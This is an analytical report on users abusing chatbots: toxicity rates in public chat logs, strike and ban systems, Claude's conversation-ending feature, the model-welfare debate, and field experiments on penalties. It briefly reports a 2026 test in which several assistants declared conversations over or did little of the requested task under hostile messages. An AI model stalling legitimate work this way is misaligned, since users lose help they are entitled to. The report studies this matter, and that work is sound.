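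Users of companion chatbots also seem to need jailbreaks less. Chu and colleagues report that the chatbots played along with about 60% to 70% of extreme sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. These shares are rough because GPT-4.1 classified the replies and matched human labels only 61.3% of the time.

The study also concludes that users "overwhelmingly" start the harmful exchanges, but its counts are less one-sided. Harassment first appeared in the opening turn for 827 users and 679 chatbots, and in the second turn for 529 users and 780 chatbots. Each screenshot starts where its owner cropped it, so earlier provocation by either side may be missing.

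### Rates in other collections

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. The researchers collected about a million conversations from April 2023 through April 2024, then ran OpenAI's moderation service and Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on them. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two tools on 142,808 conversations that people had published through share links on ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

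| Collection | Period | User messages flagged by OpenAI's service | User messages flagged by Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (English) | April–August 2023 | 3.65% | not tested |
| WildChat | April 2023–April 2024 | 6.05% | 8.12% |
| ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | 2.9% | 4.1% |

These rates are a poor measure of insults, because 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's service flagged in WildChat were sexual, and it labelled only 0.70% of all user messages as harassment. The two tools had a kappa of about 0.49, which is better agreement than between the detectors in Zeng and colleagues' audit, probably because both tools detect toxic content instead of its target. But only 3.73% of user messages were flagged by both tools, and when Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one had flagged, they found that most were toxic.

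A small group of users can produce many of the flags. In WildChat, 211 users, counted by IP address, sent a sexual jailbreak prompt called "Narotica" 3,903 times, or about 18 times each on average. Penalizing a few such users could considerably reduce the number of flags without changing how most people behave.

The choice of classifier can change which chatbot looks worst. In the ShareChat collection of conversations, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.3% of Grok's replies and 3.1% of Claude's, while Detoxify flagged 3.7% of Grok's and 6.4% of Claude's. Claude's rates are especially uncertain because the collection had only 946 Claude conversations. For all five chatbots, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Yan and colleagues write that toxic users elicit toxic replies, but a shared subject, such as a violent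 story, could raise the toxicity scores of both the messages and the replies.

The most recent collection, *sharetrawl* (2026), had 244,484 shared conversations from nine services by September 2026. Four classifiers flagged between 1.69% and 4.80% of its messages, though some had covered only part of the collection. Language models also judged whole conversations and marked 6.15% as harmful. The rate for conversations with Grok was 10.37%. The harmful category is much broader than toxicity, and 12,564 of the 14,998 conversations in it had a misinformation label. The main label for hate and harassment applied to 2,424 conversations, about 1% of all those judged.

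### What public logs leave out

Public logs come from unusual sources: Zhao and colleagues ran WildChat on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without requiring an account, and people shared the link on Reddit. They warn that anonymity may have attracted users who wanted toxic conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that WildChat's mix of subjects and purposes was closer to that of Bing Copilot's most active users than its light users. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot.

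Companies have more typical logs, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports from two AI companies don't mention erotic content, although it is plentiful in WildChat.

The age of the logs is another limit. The conversations in Zeng and colleagues' audit were three years old when it appeared in 2026, and most chatbots now run on very different models. A single model update can change toxicity rates. For example, the share of toxic replies in WildChat fell sharply after June 2023, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a new version of OpenAI's model. Findings about timing or users' motives may stay accurate longer than the rates, but researchers would have to repeat the analysis on newer logs to know.

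Publishers also remove some of the worst material. *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), which runs to the end of July 2025, omits 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's service had flagged for sexual content involving minors. As a result, some of the users an operator would most want to ban are missing from the data.

These logs contain almost no record of penalties. WildChat's files include moderation scores and a hashed IP address for each user, but no warnings, suspensions or bans. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifier, so researchers cannot count repeat offenders. SimSimi's stock refusal is the closest thing to a penalty in any of these logs, and it only blocks a message. If an operator banned someone, that person's messages would stop, and researchers using a log like WildChat's could not tell whether the user had been banned or had lost interest.

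## Company rules: how penalties on users work

Most of what outsiders know about penalties comes from companies' rules and help pages. The companies differ in what they punish and in whether a person, a program or the chatbot's own model decides.

### From a rejected message to a closed account

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, the company may warn users of its chatbot, Claude, slow down or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access, even if it only suspects a violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how users can object. Claude can also end a conversation itself, an ability Anthropic announced in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025).

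LibreChat is an open-source program that organisations can run to give people access to several companies' models. It can ban users automatically under a points system, and LibreChat's *Automated Moderation* lists the settings. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page describes the steps Google takes to penalise developers who build on its models.

| Penalty | Operator | Trigger | Duration | Who decides | What the user can do |
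|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected message | LibreChat, if the operator turns on OpenAI's moderation check | A flagged message | That message only | Software | Edit the message and send it again |
| Warning | Anthropic | Prompts that appear to break the policy | No period given | Anthropic | Send an email |
| Ended conversation | Anthropic | Continued abuse or harmful requests after Claude has tried to redirect the user | Permanent for that conversation | Claude | Give feedback or start a new chat |
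| Temporary ban | LibreChat | Every 20 points | Two hours in the documented example | Software | Ask the operator to delete the ban |
| Suspended or closed account | Anthropic | Repeated policy violations, among other reasons | No period given | Anthropic | Fill in an appeal form |
| Suspended or terminated developer access | Google | Recurring or severe abuse, or failure to fix a problem | No period given | Google | Answer if staff ask for clarification |

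A mistaken penalty at the bottom of this table harms the user far more than one at the top. Someone whose message LibreChat rejects can rephrase it in seconds, while someone whose account is wrongly closed can lose access to months of work. Anthropic reduces that loss by letting banned users log in to export their data or delete their account, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

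Users must sign in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces the policy, can then investigate. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company overturned about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's filters may block an answer as Claude produces it, but Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. On Microsoft's healthcare chatbot service, by contrast, blocked prompts count towards a block on the user, including prompts the filter blocked by mistake.

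### A strike system as an algorithm

A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty. To run a strike system, an operator must decide how many points each violation costs, when points expire, how many points bring a penalty and how long the penalty lasts. With the values that LibreChat gives as defaults or examples, the system works like this:

1. A user breaks a limit, for example by logging in too often. If the user's last violation was more than an hour ago, the old score has expired and the count starts from 0.
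2. The program adds points for the new violation. Most violations cost 1 point, and a request that does not come from a web browser costs 20.
3. If the score reaches or passes a multiple of 20, the program bans the account and the internet address it came from.
4. The ban ends after two hours.

Let *S* be the user's score, *w* the points for the new violation and *L* the limit. The program bans the user when

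⌊(*S* + *w*) / *L*⌋ > ⌊*S* / *L*⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. A user with 18 points who commits a 5-point violation goes to 23, passes 20 and receives a ban. The next ban would come at 40.

More serious violations add more points. LibreChat recommends at least 5 points for requesting a model that the operator doesn't offer, because such a request almost always comes from a script. At 5 points each, four of these requests lead to a ban. A single request from outside a browser leads to an immediate ban.

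Each new violation restarts the expiry clock for the whole score, which has odd effects. A user who commits 19 one-point violations in a minute and then stops for an hour returns to a score of zero, but a user who commits one every 59 minutes keeps every point and is banned in less than 19 hours. An operator can also set scores never to expire, as older versions of LibreChat did, but then a user who commits a one-point violation once a month would be banned in the twentieth month.

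The two-hour ban also lasts longer than the one-hour score, so the user returns with 0 points if the program records no further violations during the ban. A user's tenth ban is the same length as the first. To penalize repeat offenders more heavily, an operator would need to keep a separate count of bans.

LibreChat gives users penalty points for excessive or suspicious use, not for toxicity. If the operator turns on OpenAI's moderation service, LibreChat rejects flagged messages and tells the user to edit them, but it lists no points for them. A user who stays within the message rate limits could therefore keep sending abusive messages without getting closer to a ban.

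A moderation plugin for game chat from pm2plugins gives players penalty points for language. A flag from its AI filter adds 2 points and a flag from its swear filter adds 1. Points expire after seven days. The plugin mutes a player for 30 minutes at 5 points, removes them from the game at 10 and bans them for seven days at 15. Three AI flags in a week are enough for a mute, and eight are enough for a ban.

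These weights depend on which filter raised the flag, so a mild remark caught by the AI filter can bring a larger penalty than a vile slur caught only by the swear filter. Players cannot see their points, which makes it hard to dispute a false flag before the first mute.

Other systems let the operator act on severity directly. *Rules*, documentation from the chat software company Stream, includes an example that temporarily bans a user for a single message labeled as hate with "critical" severity. The example gives the reason for the ban as "Severe harassment", even though the hate label triggers it. If an operator copied the example, a banned user could end up disputing the wrong accusation.

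### Harmless users who collect strikes

Suppose a harmless user sends 1,000 messages to a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The user can expect one false flag. Three strikes is a common limit, and Scatter Lab has used a three-strikes policy on its app zeta. If the errors are independent and *λ* is the expected number of false flags, the chance of three or more is approximately

1 − e^(−*λ*) (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2).

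With *λ* = 1 this is 8.0%. On a service with 100,000 such users, about 8,000 harmless people would reach three strikes.

The operator can reduce this number in several ways. The table shows the effect of each one alone, for a user who sends ten messages a day for 100 days.

| Rule | False strikes expected over 100 days | Chance of holding three at once |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag counts and strikes never expire | 1 | 8.0% |
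| Strikes expire after seven days | 1 | 0.2% |
| A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate to 0.02% | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| Reviewers check every flag and dismiss 90% of the false ones | 0.1 | 0.015% |

Letting strikes expire is easy, but it protects light users better than heavy ones. Someone who sends all 1,000 messages in one week, as a user of a companion chatbot might, still has an 8% chance of three strikes. Expiry also helps some real offenders, because a user who abuses the chatbot once every four days never has more than two strikes that are less than a week old.

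A stricter threshold misses more abuse, but this matters less in a strike system meant for persistent offenders. In the earlier example, the higher threshold cut false flags to a fifth and lowered recall from 90% to 70%. At 70% recall, a user who sends ten abusive messages would still have a 99.8% chance of collecting three strikes. For a user who sends only three, the chance falls from 73% to 34%.

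Human review has the largest effect in the table but also takes the most work. Reviewers would have to read about 100,000 false flags from the 100,000 harmless users, plus all the correct flags. The operator could reduce this work by reviewing only accounts that reach three strikes, which would leave about 8,000 harmless accounts to check. But if reviewers wrongly upheld the penalty for 10% of those accounts, about 800 harmless users would be penalized, compared with about 15 if reviewers had checked every flag.

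All these figures assume independent errors. Suppose instead that one user in twenty writes in a dialect or slang that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the time, and the rate for everyone else is low enough to keep the average at 0.1%. The number of harmless users with three strikes falls to about 6,500 out of 100,000, but nearly everyone in the dialect or slang group reaches three strikes, and they make up three quarters of the total. Reviewers who don't know the dialect may repeat the classifier's mistake. An operator should therefore check who receives penalties as well as how many people do.

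### Immediate bans and staff review

Some violations are too serious for a strike system. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*, the company immediately bans accounts that upload or request child sexual abuse material. Its child safety team reports every upload and request to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. OpenAI finds known images by matching their digital fingerprints against a vetted library, and uses a classifier to look for new ones.

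An immediate ban requires much greater accuracy, because a single false flag is enough to ban a harmless user. To keep the chance of a wrongful ban below one in 10,000 for a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages, a fully automatic system could wrongly flag at most one message in ten million. No toxicity classifier described so far has a false-flag rate near that low. A match with a known image is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score. When a classifier flags a text request, a person needs to read it before anyone closes the account.

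Google's process for developers is slower. If an automated classifier detects suspicious activity on Vertex AI, the service through which companies use Google's models, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 30 days. Authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Google may suspend or terminate access if the customer fails to address the behaviour, or if the abuse is severe or recurs.

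Asking before acting lets a customer explain that the flagged text came from a novel or a safety test. But Google's reviewers have less to check a flag against when prompts are not stored. The logging does not cover customers who pay by invoice, and others can apply to opt out.

These penalties fall on the developer, even when one of its users is responsible for the abuse. Anthropic likewise bases its warnings to developers on the amount of violating behaviour across their entire account. A developer whose app sends a million harmless messages through a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would get about 1,000 false flags, so a fixed limit on the number of flags would penalise apps for having many users. A limit on the share of messages flagged would be fairer. Developers also have good reason to penalise abusive users themselves, before a penalty from the model's supplier affects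 all their users. Microsoft gives its customers a list of potentially abusive users, which they can use as a starting point.

### Rules about abusing the chatbot

Scatter Lab gave Luda a penalty system in 2022. In its *zeta Usage Policy (for English Version Users)* (2026), dated 14 August, the company writes that its safety measures cannot make zeta free from "deliberate misuse, such as repeated abuse", and asks users to cooperate.

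The policy covers users, the people who create characters, the chatbots' output and automatic translations, as well as behaviour outside the app that could undermine the app's safe operation. For anything it leaves out, Scatter Lab relies on its other terms, the law and "generally accepted social norms". This breadth lets the company respond to new kinds of abuse, but users cannot easily tell in advance what is prohibited.

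Scatter Lab also treats everything done while logged in to an account as done by the account holder, barring exceptional circumstances. A strike system needs a rule like this because users could otherwise avoid strikes by claiming that someone else had used their account. But combined with rules that cover the chatbot's output, the rule could make users responsible for replies they did not ask for.

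The same behaviour can be acceptable on one service and forbidden on another. zeta offers adults an "Unlimited Mode" with fewer restrictions. Anthropic prohibits all erotic chats and any jailbreaks it hasn't authorised. Someone who presses Claude for sexual talk may therefore break Anthropic's rules without insulting anyone.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *2026 Usage Policy update*, which added a rule that users must not "engage in sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". News reports disagreed about the penalty. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, gave the impression that abusive users would lose their accounts, but Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, found no explicit mention of banning users for breaking the rule.

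The disagreement stems from the policy's wording. Its introduction reserves Anthropic's right to warn, suspend or ban users for any suspected violation, but there is no penalty in the line about cruelty or the lines around it. Anthropic can therefore ban someone for cruelty to Claude, but it has not announced that it will do so routinely. Sood cites a post on X by an Anthropic employee who said that ending conversations would remain the main response. The post is a useful sign of the company's intentions, but it does not bind the company as its policy does.

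CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying in its announcement that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". It does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction, or testing and research, so a user can write "You're useless, you keep making the same mistake" without breaking the rule.

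The policy contains none of these exceptions, only the words "sustained" and "needless". A novelist warned for a cruel scene would have to cite the announcement to show that the scene was allowed. A classifier that reads single messages cannot apply either word, because "sustained" depends on the whole conversation and "needless" on why the user is writing. Even a person who reads the whole conversation may have to guess the user's purpose.

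### Claude's ability to end a conversation

The main response to abuse of Claude is to end the conversation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps in August 2025, before the rule existed. Claude may end a conversation when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic instructs Claude not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, since this could cut that person off from help.

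After Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send new messages in it, but they can start a new chat immediately, and their other conversations are unaffected. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended conversation and continue from there. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long conversations that are important to them. Because a determined user can resume the abuse in seconds, the measure is much more effective at stopping an exchange than at punishing the user.

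Anthropic based Claude's ability to end conversations on tests of Claude Opus 4 before its release. The company reported that the model preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations when simulations allowed it. The company's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for help with terrorism, so the findings concern requests for harmful content at least as much as insults.

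It is unclear how often Claude ends conversations. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, but Goa (2026) points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that the company has published no figures to check this against. A reporter for The Decoder tried to get Claude to end a conversation, but it kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). This is consistent with Claude rarely using the feature, but one attempt isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

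### Reasons for penalties

Operators penalise users to protect other people or the service or, in Anthropic's case, to avoid possible harm to the model. OpenAI's immediate bans for child abuse material are meant to protect children. LibreChat's *Automated Moderation System* presents its points as a way to protect the service from a few bad actors who overload a server or exploit its access to AI models. Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end conversations mainly because of possible harm to the model, but says the feature is also relevant to broader safety.

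The appropriate penalty depends on the reason for it. If someone is seeking child abuse material, ending the conversation still leaves children exposed to that person. A two-hour ban is enough to stop a runaway script. Ending a conversation is enough to spare a model one distressing exchange, and closing the account adds protection only if the user would otherwise return.

The idea that a model can be harmed is the most disputed. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in an essay that Goa quotes: "AIs are not conscious. They do not feel, experience, or suffer." He argues that Anthropic's evidence is circular, because the company trains Claude on a document that describes its moral status as uncertain, and Claude then behaves as if the uncertainty were real.

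This is a strong objection to using Claude's own statements as evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, gave itself a 15% to 20% chance of being conscious, and its training could have produced that answer whether or not it feels anything. But the weakness of this evidence doesn't show that a model cannot suffer. To reach his conclusion, Suleyman also has to argue that consciousness is probably a biological property that software cannot have, which is much harder to establish.

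Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude is conscious. It argues that the question is open and that cheap precautions are worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a model can suffer, *h* the harm that a penalty would prevent if it can, and *c* the cost to the user. On this argument a penalty is justified when

*ph* > *c*.

Nobody knows *p* or *h*, so the formula cannot settle the dispute, but it does show that the size of the penalty matters. A user loses almost nothing when a conversation ends if they can immediately start another. A user whose account is closed loses much more, particularly if they depend on Claude for work, so an argument for ending conversations is not enough to justify bans.

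Suleyman also fears that an AI that believes it has rights could be impossible to control. Ending a chat is a very small power, and Anthropic can withdraw it. His objection is stronger against the training that may encourage such beliefs than against a rule for users.

Others defend the rule without assuming that Claude can feel anything. Jackson Stakeman, a general manager at the AI services firm Sparq, told the news agency AFP that AI systems are like a mirror because they "reflect what we put in, at scale". SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) suggests that the rule might protect users from the habits they rehearse, protect the people they talk to later, or protect future models trained on records of how people treated the current ones. Neither source reports evidence that cruelty to chatbots has these effects. Anthropic's exception for dark fiction also fits poorly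 with the idea that rehearsing cruelty is the danger, since someone writing a torture scene may type much the same words as someone abusing Claude.

In *Anthropic Is Banning ‘Cruel’ Treatment of Claude. Yes, the Chatbot*, Prada (2026) objects that technology companies are protecting a chatbot while women, LGBTQ people and racial minorities face relentless harassment online. This is a fair complaint about the industry's priorities but a weaker one about Anthropic's policy, because the same part of the policy forbids using Claude to bully or harass individuals or to coordinate harassment. Anthropic also doesn't run a large social network where it could remove abusive posts.

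The rule can protect only the models that Anthropic runs. In September 2026, a project called the AI Torture Chamber drew public anger. According to SmarterArticles, someone had run Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a MacBook and altered its internal activity until it wrote sentences such as "I feel like I'm drowning". Anyone can download that model, so there is no account for a company to close.

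### Banned users who come back

A ban applies to an account, and a person can often open another. Anthropic prohibits banned users from returning through a new or existing account, and other people from giving them access. To enforce the ban on returning, it must first recognise that two accounts belong to the same person, and someone already banned for breaking the rules has little to fear from breaking another.

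LibreChat makes evasion harder by blocking the user's internet address as well. This can also block people who did nothing wrong, because a household, school or office may share one address. The banned person may be able to get around the block by switching to a mobile connection. Payment details or a phone number are harder to replace, but a service that requires them collects more personal data from everyone.

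Users have more reason to evade a long ban than a short one. Few people would set up a new account to avoid a two-hour wait, but many would to avoid a permanent ban. Short bans therefore have an advantage as a penalty for ordinary insults, provided they change how people behave when they return.

Even an effective ban removes a person from only one service. Before the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the shooter. A ban can stop someone from using a chatbot to plan violence, but it does not warn anyone, and it may leave the company unable to see what the person does next. A company that also alerts the police may prevent an attack, but credible threats are so rare among violent messages that even an accurate classifier would mostly flag people who pose no danger. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it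 takes advice on such decisions from psychiatrists, civil liberties experts and law enforcement specialists, among others.

### Legal duties to penalise users

Companies choose most of these penalties themselves, but China requires some by law. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service must warn the user, restrict features, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. The law does not require a penalty for insulting a chatbot unless the message is also illegal. But China bans much more speech than most democracies do, and a provider that fears the regulator has reason to penalise too many users rather than too few.

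The Korea Communications Commission's 2025 guideline on protecting users of generative AI is voluntary, so it does not legally require companies such as Scatter Lab to warn or ban users.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, to warn and then suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The law generally does not treat a private chat as a platform, but some chatbot features can fall within its scope. Anthropic publishes reports under the act for certain features of Claude.ai.

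The act also requires platforms to consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person has posted, how serious the items are and, where possible, what the person intended. A simple strike counter uses only the number. An operator that also considered the share would be less likely to punish a harmless user just because they had sent a thousand messages.

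## Field experiments: what changes users' behaviour

If flags fall the week after a company suspends abusive users, the company needs a comparison group to tell whether the suspensions caused the drop. Field experiments provide one, usually by assigning users to treatments at random. Researchers have tested replies, filters, warnings and suspensions this way, mostly on services where people abuse each other rather than a chatbot.

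### Replies to people who insult a voice chatbot

Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, studied abusive users of their chatbot for the Alexa Prize, a competition in which Amazon connected anyone who told their Alexa device "let's chat" to a randomly chosen university team's chatbot. Between 23 May and 23 August 2020, the researchers collected 13,276 conversations with offensive language, more than half of it sexual.

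After detecting an offensive remark, the chatbot picked one reply strategy and kept to it for the whole conversation. The simplest strategy was to avoid the subject by saying "I'd rather not talk about that." In other strategies, the chatbot asked why the user had made the remark, called it inappropriate, or sympathised with the user's wish to discuss the subject. Some strategies added the user's name, and some added a redirect, a question on a new topic such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" The chatbot used each of the three strategies that included the user's name in about half as many conversations as each of the other five. Group sizes were similar within each of these two sets, which suggests that it picked at random.

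The main measure was the re-offence ratio, the share of conversations in which the user made another offensive remark after the chatbot's first reply. Li and colleagues also counted the turns until the next offence and, if there was none, the turns until the conversation ended.

| Reply | Conversations | Re-offence ratio | Turns until next offence | Turns until end, if no further offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
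| Avoidance | 1,724 | 91.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Avoidance, name | 867 | 93.8% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Asking why | 1,755 | 95.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Asking why, name | 836 | 94.7% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Criticism, redirect | 1,859 | 47.1% | 6.8 | 12.3 |
| Avoidance, redirect | 1,759 | 46.6% | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| Empathy, redirect | 1,814 | 43.2% | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Avoidance, name, redirect | 860 | 40.6% | 8.6 | 16.3 |

The paper's main result is that the ratio fell from 92% with plain avoidance to 43% with empathy and a redirect. The redirect accounts for nearly all of the drop, since adding one to plain avoidance lowered the ratio to 46.6%. Adding empathy lowered it by another 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3. The last row has the lowest ratio, but the chatbot could use a name only if the user had given one, and those users may differ from the rest. Criticising the user worked no better than politely changing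 the subject.

A redirect, such as a question about music, may stop abuse mainly by giving users something else to talk about, rather than by reforming them. Users who are told only "I'd rather not talk about that" have little to respond to, and the few who didn't offend again after that reply left almost at once. The study tracked users only until the conversation ended, so it can't show whether they abused the chatbot again the next day.

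The empathetic script included the words "Sorry to disappoint". In chat logs, Zeng and colleagues found more hostility after apologies, but in this experiment an apology followed by a new topic did at least as well as avoidance followed by the same change of topic. Li and colleagues worried that if Alexa, which has a female voice by default, replied politely to sexual abuse and never objected, users might learn that such behaviour goes unnoticed.

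These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the 2020 chatbot made small talk and answered abuse with scripted replies, while current assistants write their own replies and usually have a task to finish. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 48 conversations each, sending a harmless request followed by four increasingly hostile messages. By the last message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had said the conversation was over in 24 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Claude Fable 5 never said this, and although it objected to the user's tone in 47 of its 48 final replies, it always said it was still available. It did any work on the task in only 7 of those replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

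The most effective reply in the 2020 study has no obvious equivalent here, because a question about someone's favourite musician would be a strange answer to a person who wants their code fixed. The hostile messages in the 2026 study came from a script that continued in the same way whatever the model answered, so the study shows how assistants now react but not which reaction calms people down.

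### Moderation and retention at Chai

Operators may hesitate to moderate because they fear losing users. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) tested whether moderation drives users away from the chat app run by Chai Research, where they all worked. They assigned separate groups of new users to five versions of a chatbot and measured retention, the share who came back to the app 30 days after signing up.

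Two of the versions used the same model, which Chai had trained on replies that users had rewritten, including unsafe ones. One of them also had a moderation layer that rejected unsafe text. Compared with the baseline version, retention was 27.6% higher without the layer and 34.5% higher with it. The paper says the layer rejected "user responses", which could mean the users' own messages or the chatbot's replies to them. Blocking users' messages would be a mild penalty, while replacing bad replies would just improve the product.

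The percentages are relative to a baseline the paper doesn't give. If 10% of baseline users came back, the two return rates would be about 12.8% and 13.5%. Chai would then have needed more than 18,000 new users in each group to distinguish a gap that small from chance. The paper reports neither group sizes nor margins of error.

Safety alone did not explain retention. A version trained only on safe rewrites produced the safest replies of the five, but its retention, 20.6% above the baseline, was lower than that of the unsafe model without moderation. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on users' rewrites mattered more than safety. The result may not apply to a work assistant, or even to a companion app with a better model than the small one Chai used in 2023. Retention also does not measure conduct, since a user who returns after 30 days may do so to abuse the chatbot.

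### Reddit users who talked it over with a chatbot

Moderators usually respond to toxic comments by deleting them or banning the writer. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead tested conversation with a chatbot as a response to abuse of other people. They preregistered the experiment, meaning that they recorded the plan in advance.

Researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities to invite 7,393 people who had just had a comment removed that the Perspective API also scored as toxic. Of these, 893 agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4.

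| Wave | Condition | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2023 | Control | 91 |
| | Chatbot explains why the comment was inappropriate | 106 |
| | Chatbot tells stories about the harm of toxic comments | 98 |
| | Chatbot appeals to the community's norms | 101 |
| December 2023–April 2024 | Control | 249 |
| | Chatbot asks what makes online conversations productive | 135 |
| | Chatbot asks about something the user isn't proud of doing online | 113 |

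In the second wave, the chatbots avoided discussing the removed comment because participants in the first wave had become defensive and found them condescending. After this change, the share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One participant promised to "spread less toxicity online".

Foote and colleagues found that no condition differed significantly from the control group on any measure of behaviour, and neither did all the chatbots combined. They compared the average toxicity score and the share of toxic comments for each person in the four weeks before and after the removal. They also checked whether moderators removed another comment and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account.

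The experiment could have missed a small benefit. If 30% of the control group had another comment removed, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 percentage points in the first wave and 8 in the second. The treatment was also light, with each side typically sending three messages, and the treated groups include people who never answered the chatbot's first question. Users with more toxic histories were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the people who responded best may have had little toxic behaviour to change. The experiment does show that a user's remorse in a chat is not proof of reform.

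### Longer and shorter suspensions on Roblox

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns chatbot users to a warning, a timeout, an ended conversation or a ban and then counts their abusive messages. The Decoder reports that Anthropic calls Claude's ability to end chats an "ongoing experiment", but Anthropic has not published a comparison between users whose chats Claude ended and users whose chats continued. The evidence on penalties is therefore indirect and comes from services where people interact with each other.

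The largest tests took place on Roblox, an online gaming platform. In a 26-day experiment in the summer of 2024, Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, who all worked for Roblox at the time, compared suspensions of different lengths (*In Suspense About Suspensions?*, 2025). They left out the most serious violations and users under 13.

| | First violation in a month | Second violation in a month |
|---|---|---|
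| Users | 511,304 | 262,745 |
| Suspensions compared | 1 hour and 1 day | 1 day and 3 days |
| Reoffended after the shorter one | 27.0% | 47.2% |
| Reoffended after the longer one | 25.2% | 43.4% |
| Relative fall | 6.7% | 8.1% |

The longer suspension had its largest effect on people with no earlier violations on record. Suspending them for a day instead of an hour reduced reoffending by 12.6%, compared with 4.4% for people with five or more earlier violations. Three-day suspensions reduced the number of days users were active on Roblox by only 1.7%, and total playing time did not change significantly in either test.

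Part of the benefit arises because reoffences were counted from the start of the suspension, so suspended users had less time to offend. By day 7 of the second test, 38.2% of users with the one-day suspension had reoffended, compared with 33.5% of those with the three-day one. By day 21 the shares were 63.0% and 60.1%. Among users who had not reoffended by day 7, about 40% in both groups did so in the next two weeks. This comparison is rough, since only users suspended early in the test could be followed for 21 days. But it suggests that the gap remaining at three weeks, which Gleason and colleagues present as a lasting effect, mostly arose in the first week.

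Many suspended users evidently switched to another account. While the longer suspension was still running, it reduced reoffending by only 33% in the first test and 26% in the second, whereas a suspension that nobody could get around would have reduced it by 100%. The researchers could detect reoffending on other accounts because they grouped the accounts that Roblox believed belonged to one person.

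Every user in both tests was suspended, so the results cannot show how a suspension compares with doing nothing. They support making a first suspension last a day instead of an hour. According to Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior*, the findings have already influenced Roblox's policy.

### Warnings, deletions and closed communities

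A warning is a milder penalty than a suspension. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a test of warnings on Pigg Party, a Japanese avatar chat app with many teenage users. Takano works for the company that runs the app. A model predicted which users were likely to commit or suffer violations linked to sexual grooming, such as asking for photographs. For 138 days in 2022, the app sent a warning message to high-risk users in one half of its population (12,842 people) and no message to those in the other half (12,844).

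The message told people that their way of playing "may involve you in trouble" and repeated three rules, including not to arrange meetings in person. Women who received it committed and suffered fewer violations for 12 weeks. The effect on men was limited, which is a serious weakness in a measure against predators. None of the study's five hypotheses predicted a difference between the sexes, so the result for women needs to be replicated. Users who received the message were active on about as many days as those who didn't, so people leaving probably didn't cause the improvement.

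Facebook's software deleted comments that scored above a threshold. First-time offenders also received a warning, and repeat offenders a 24-hour ban on posting. People whose comments scored just above the threshold were otherwise nearly the same as people whose comments scored just below it. This created a natural experiment, in which circumstances produce comparable groups without random assignment. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) compared the two groups.

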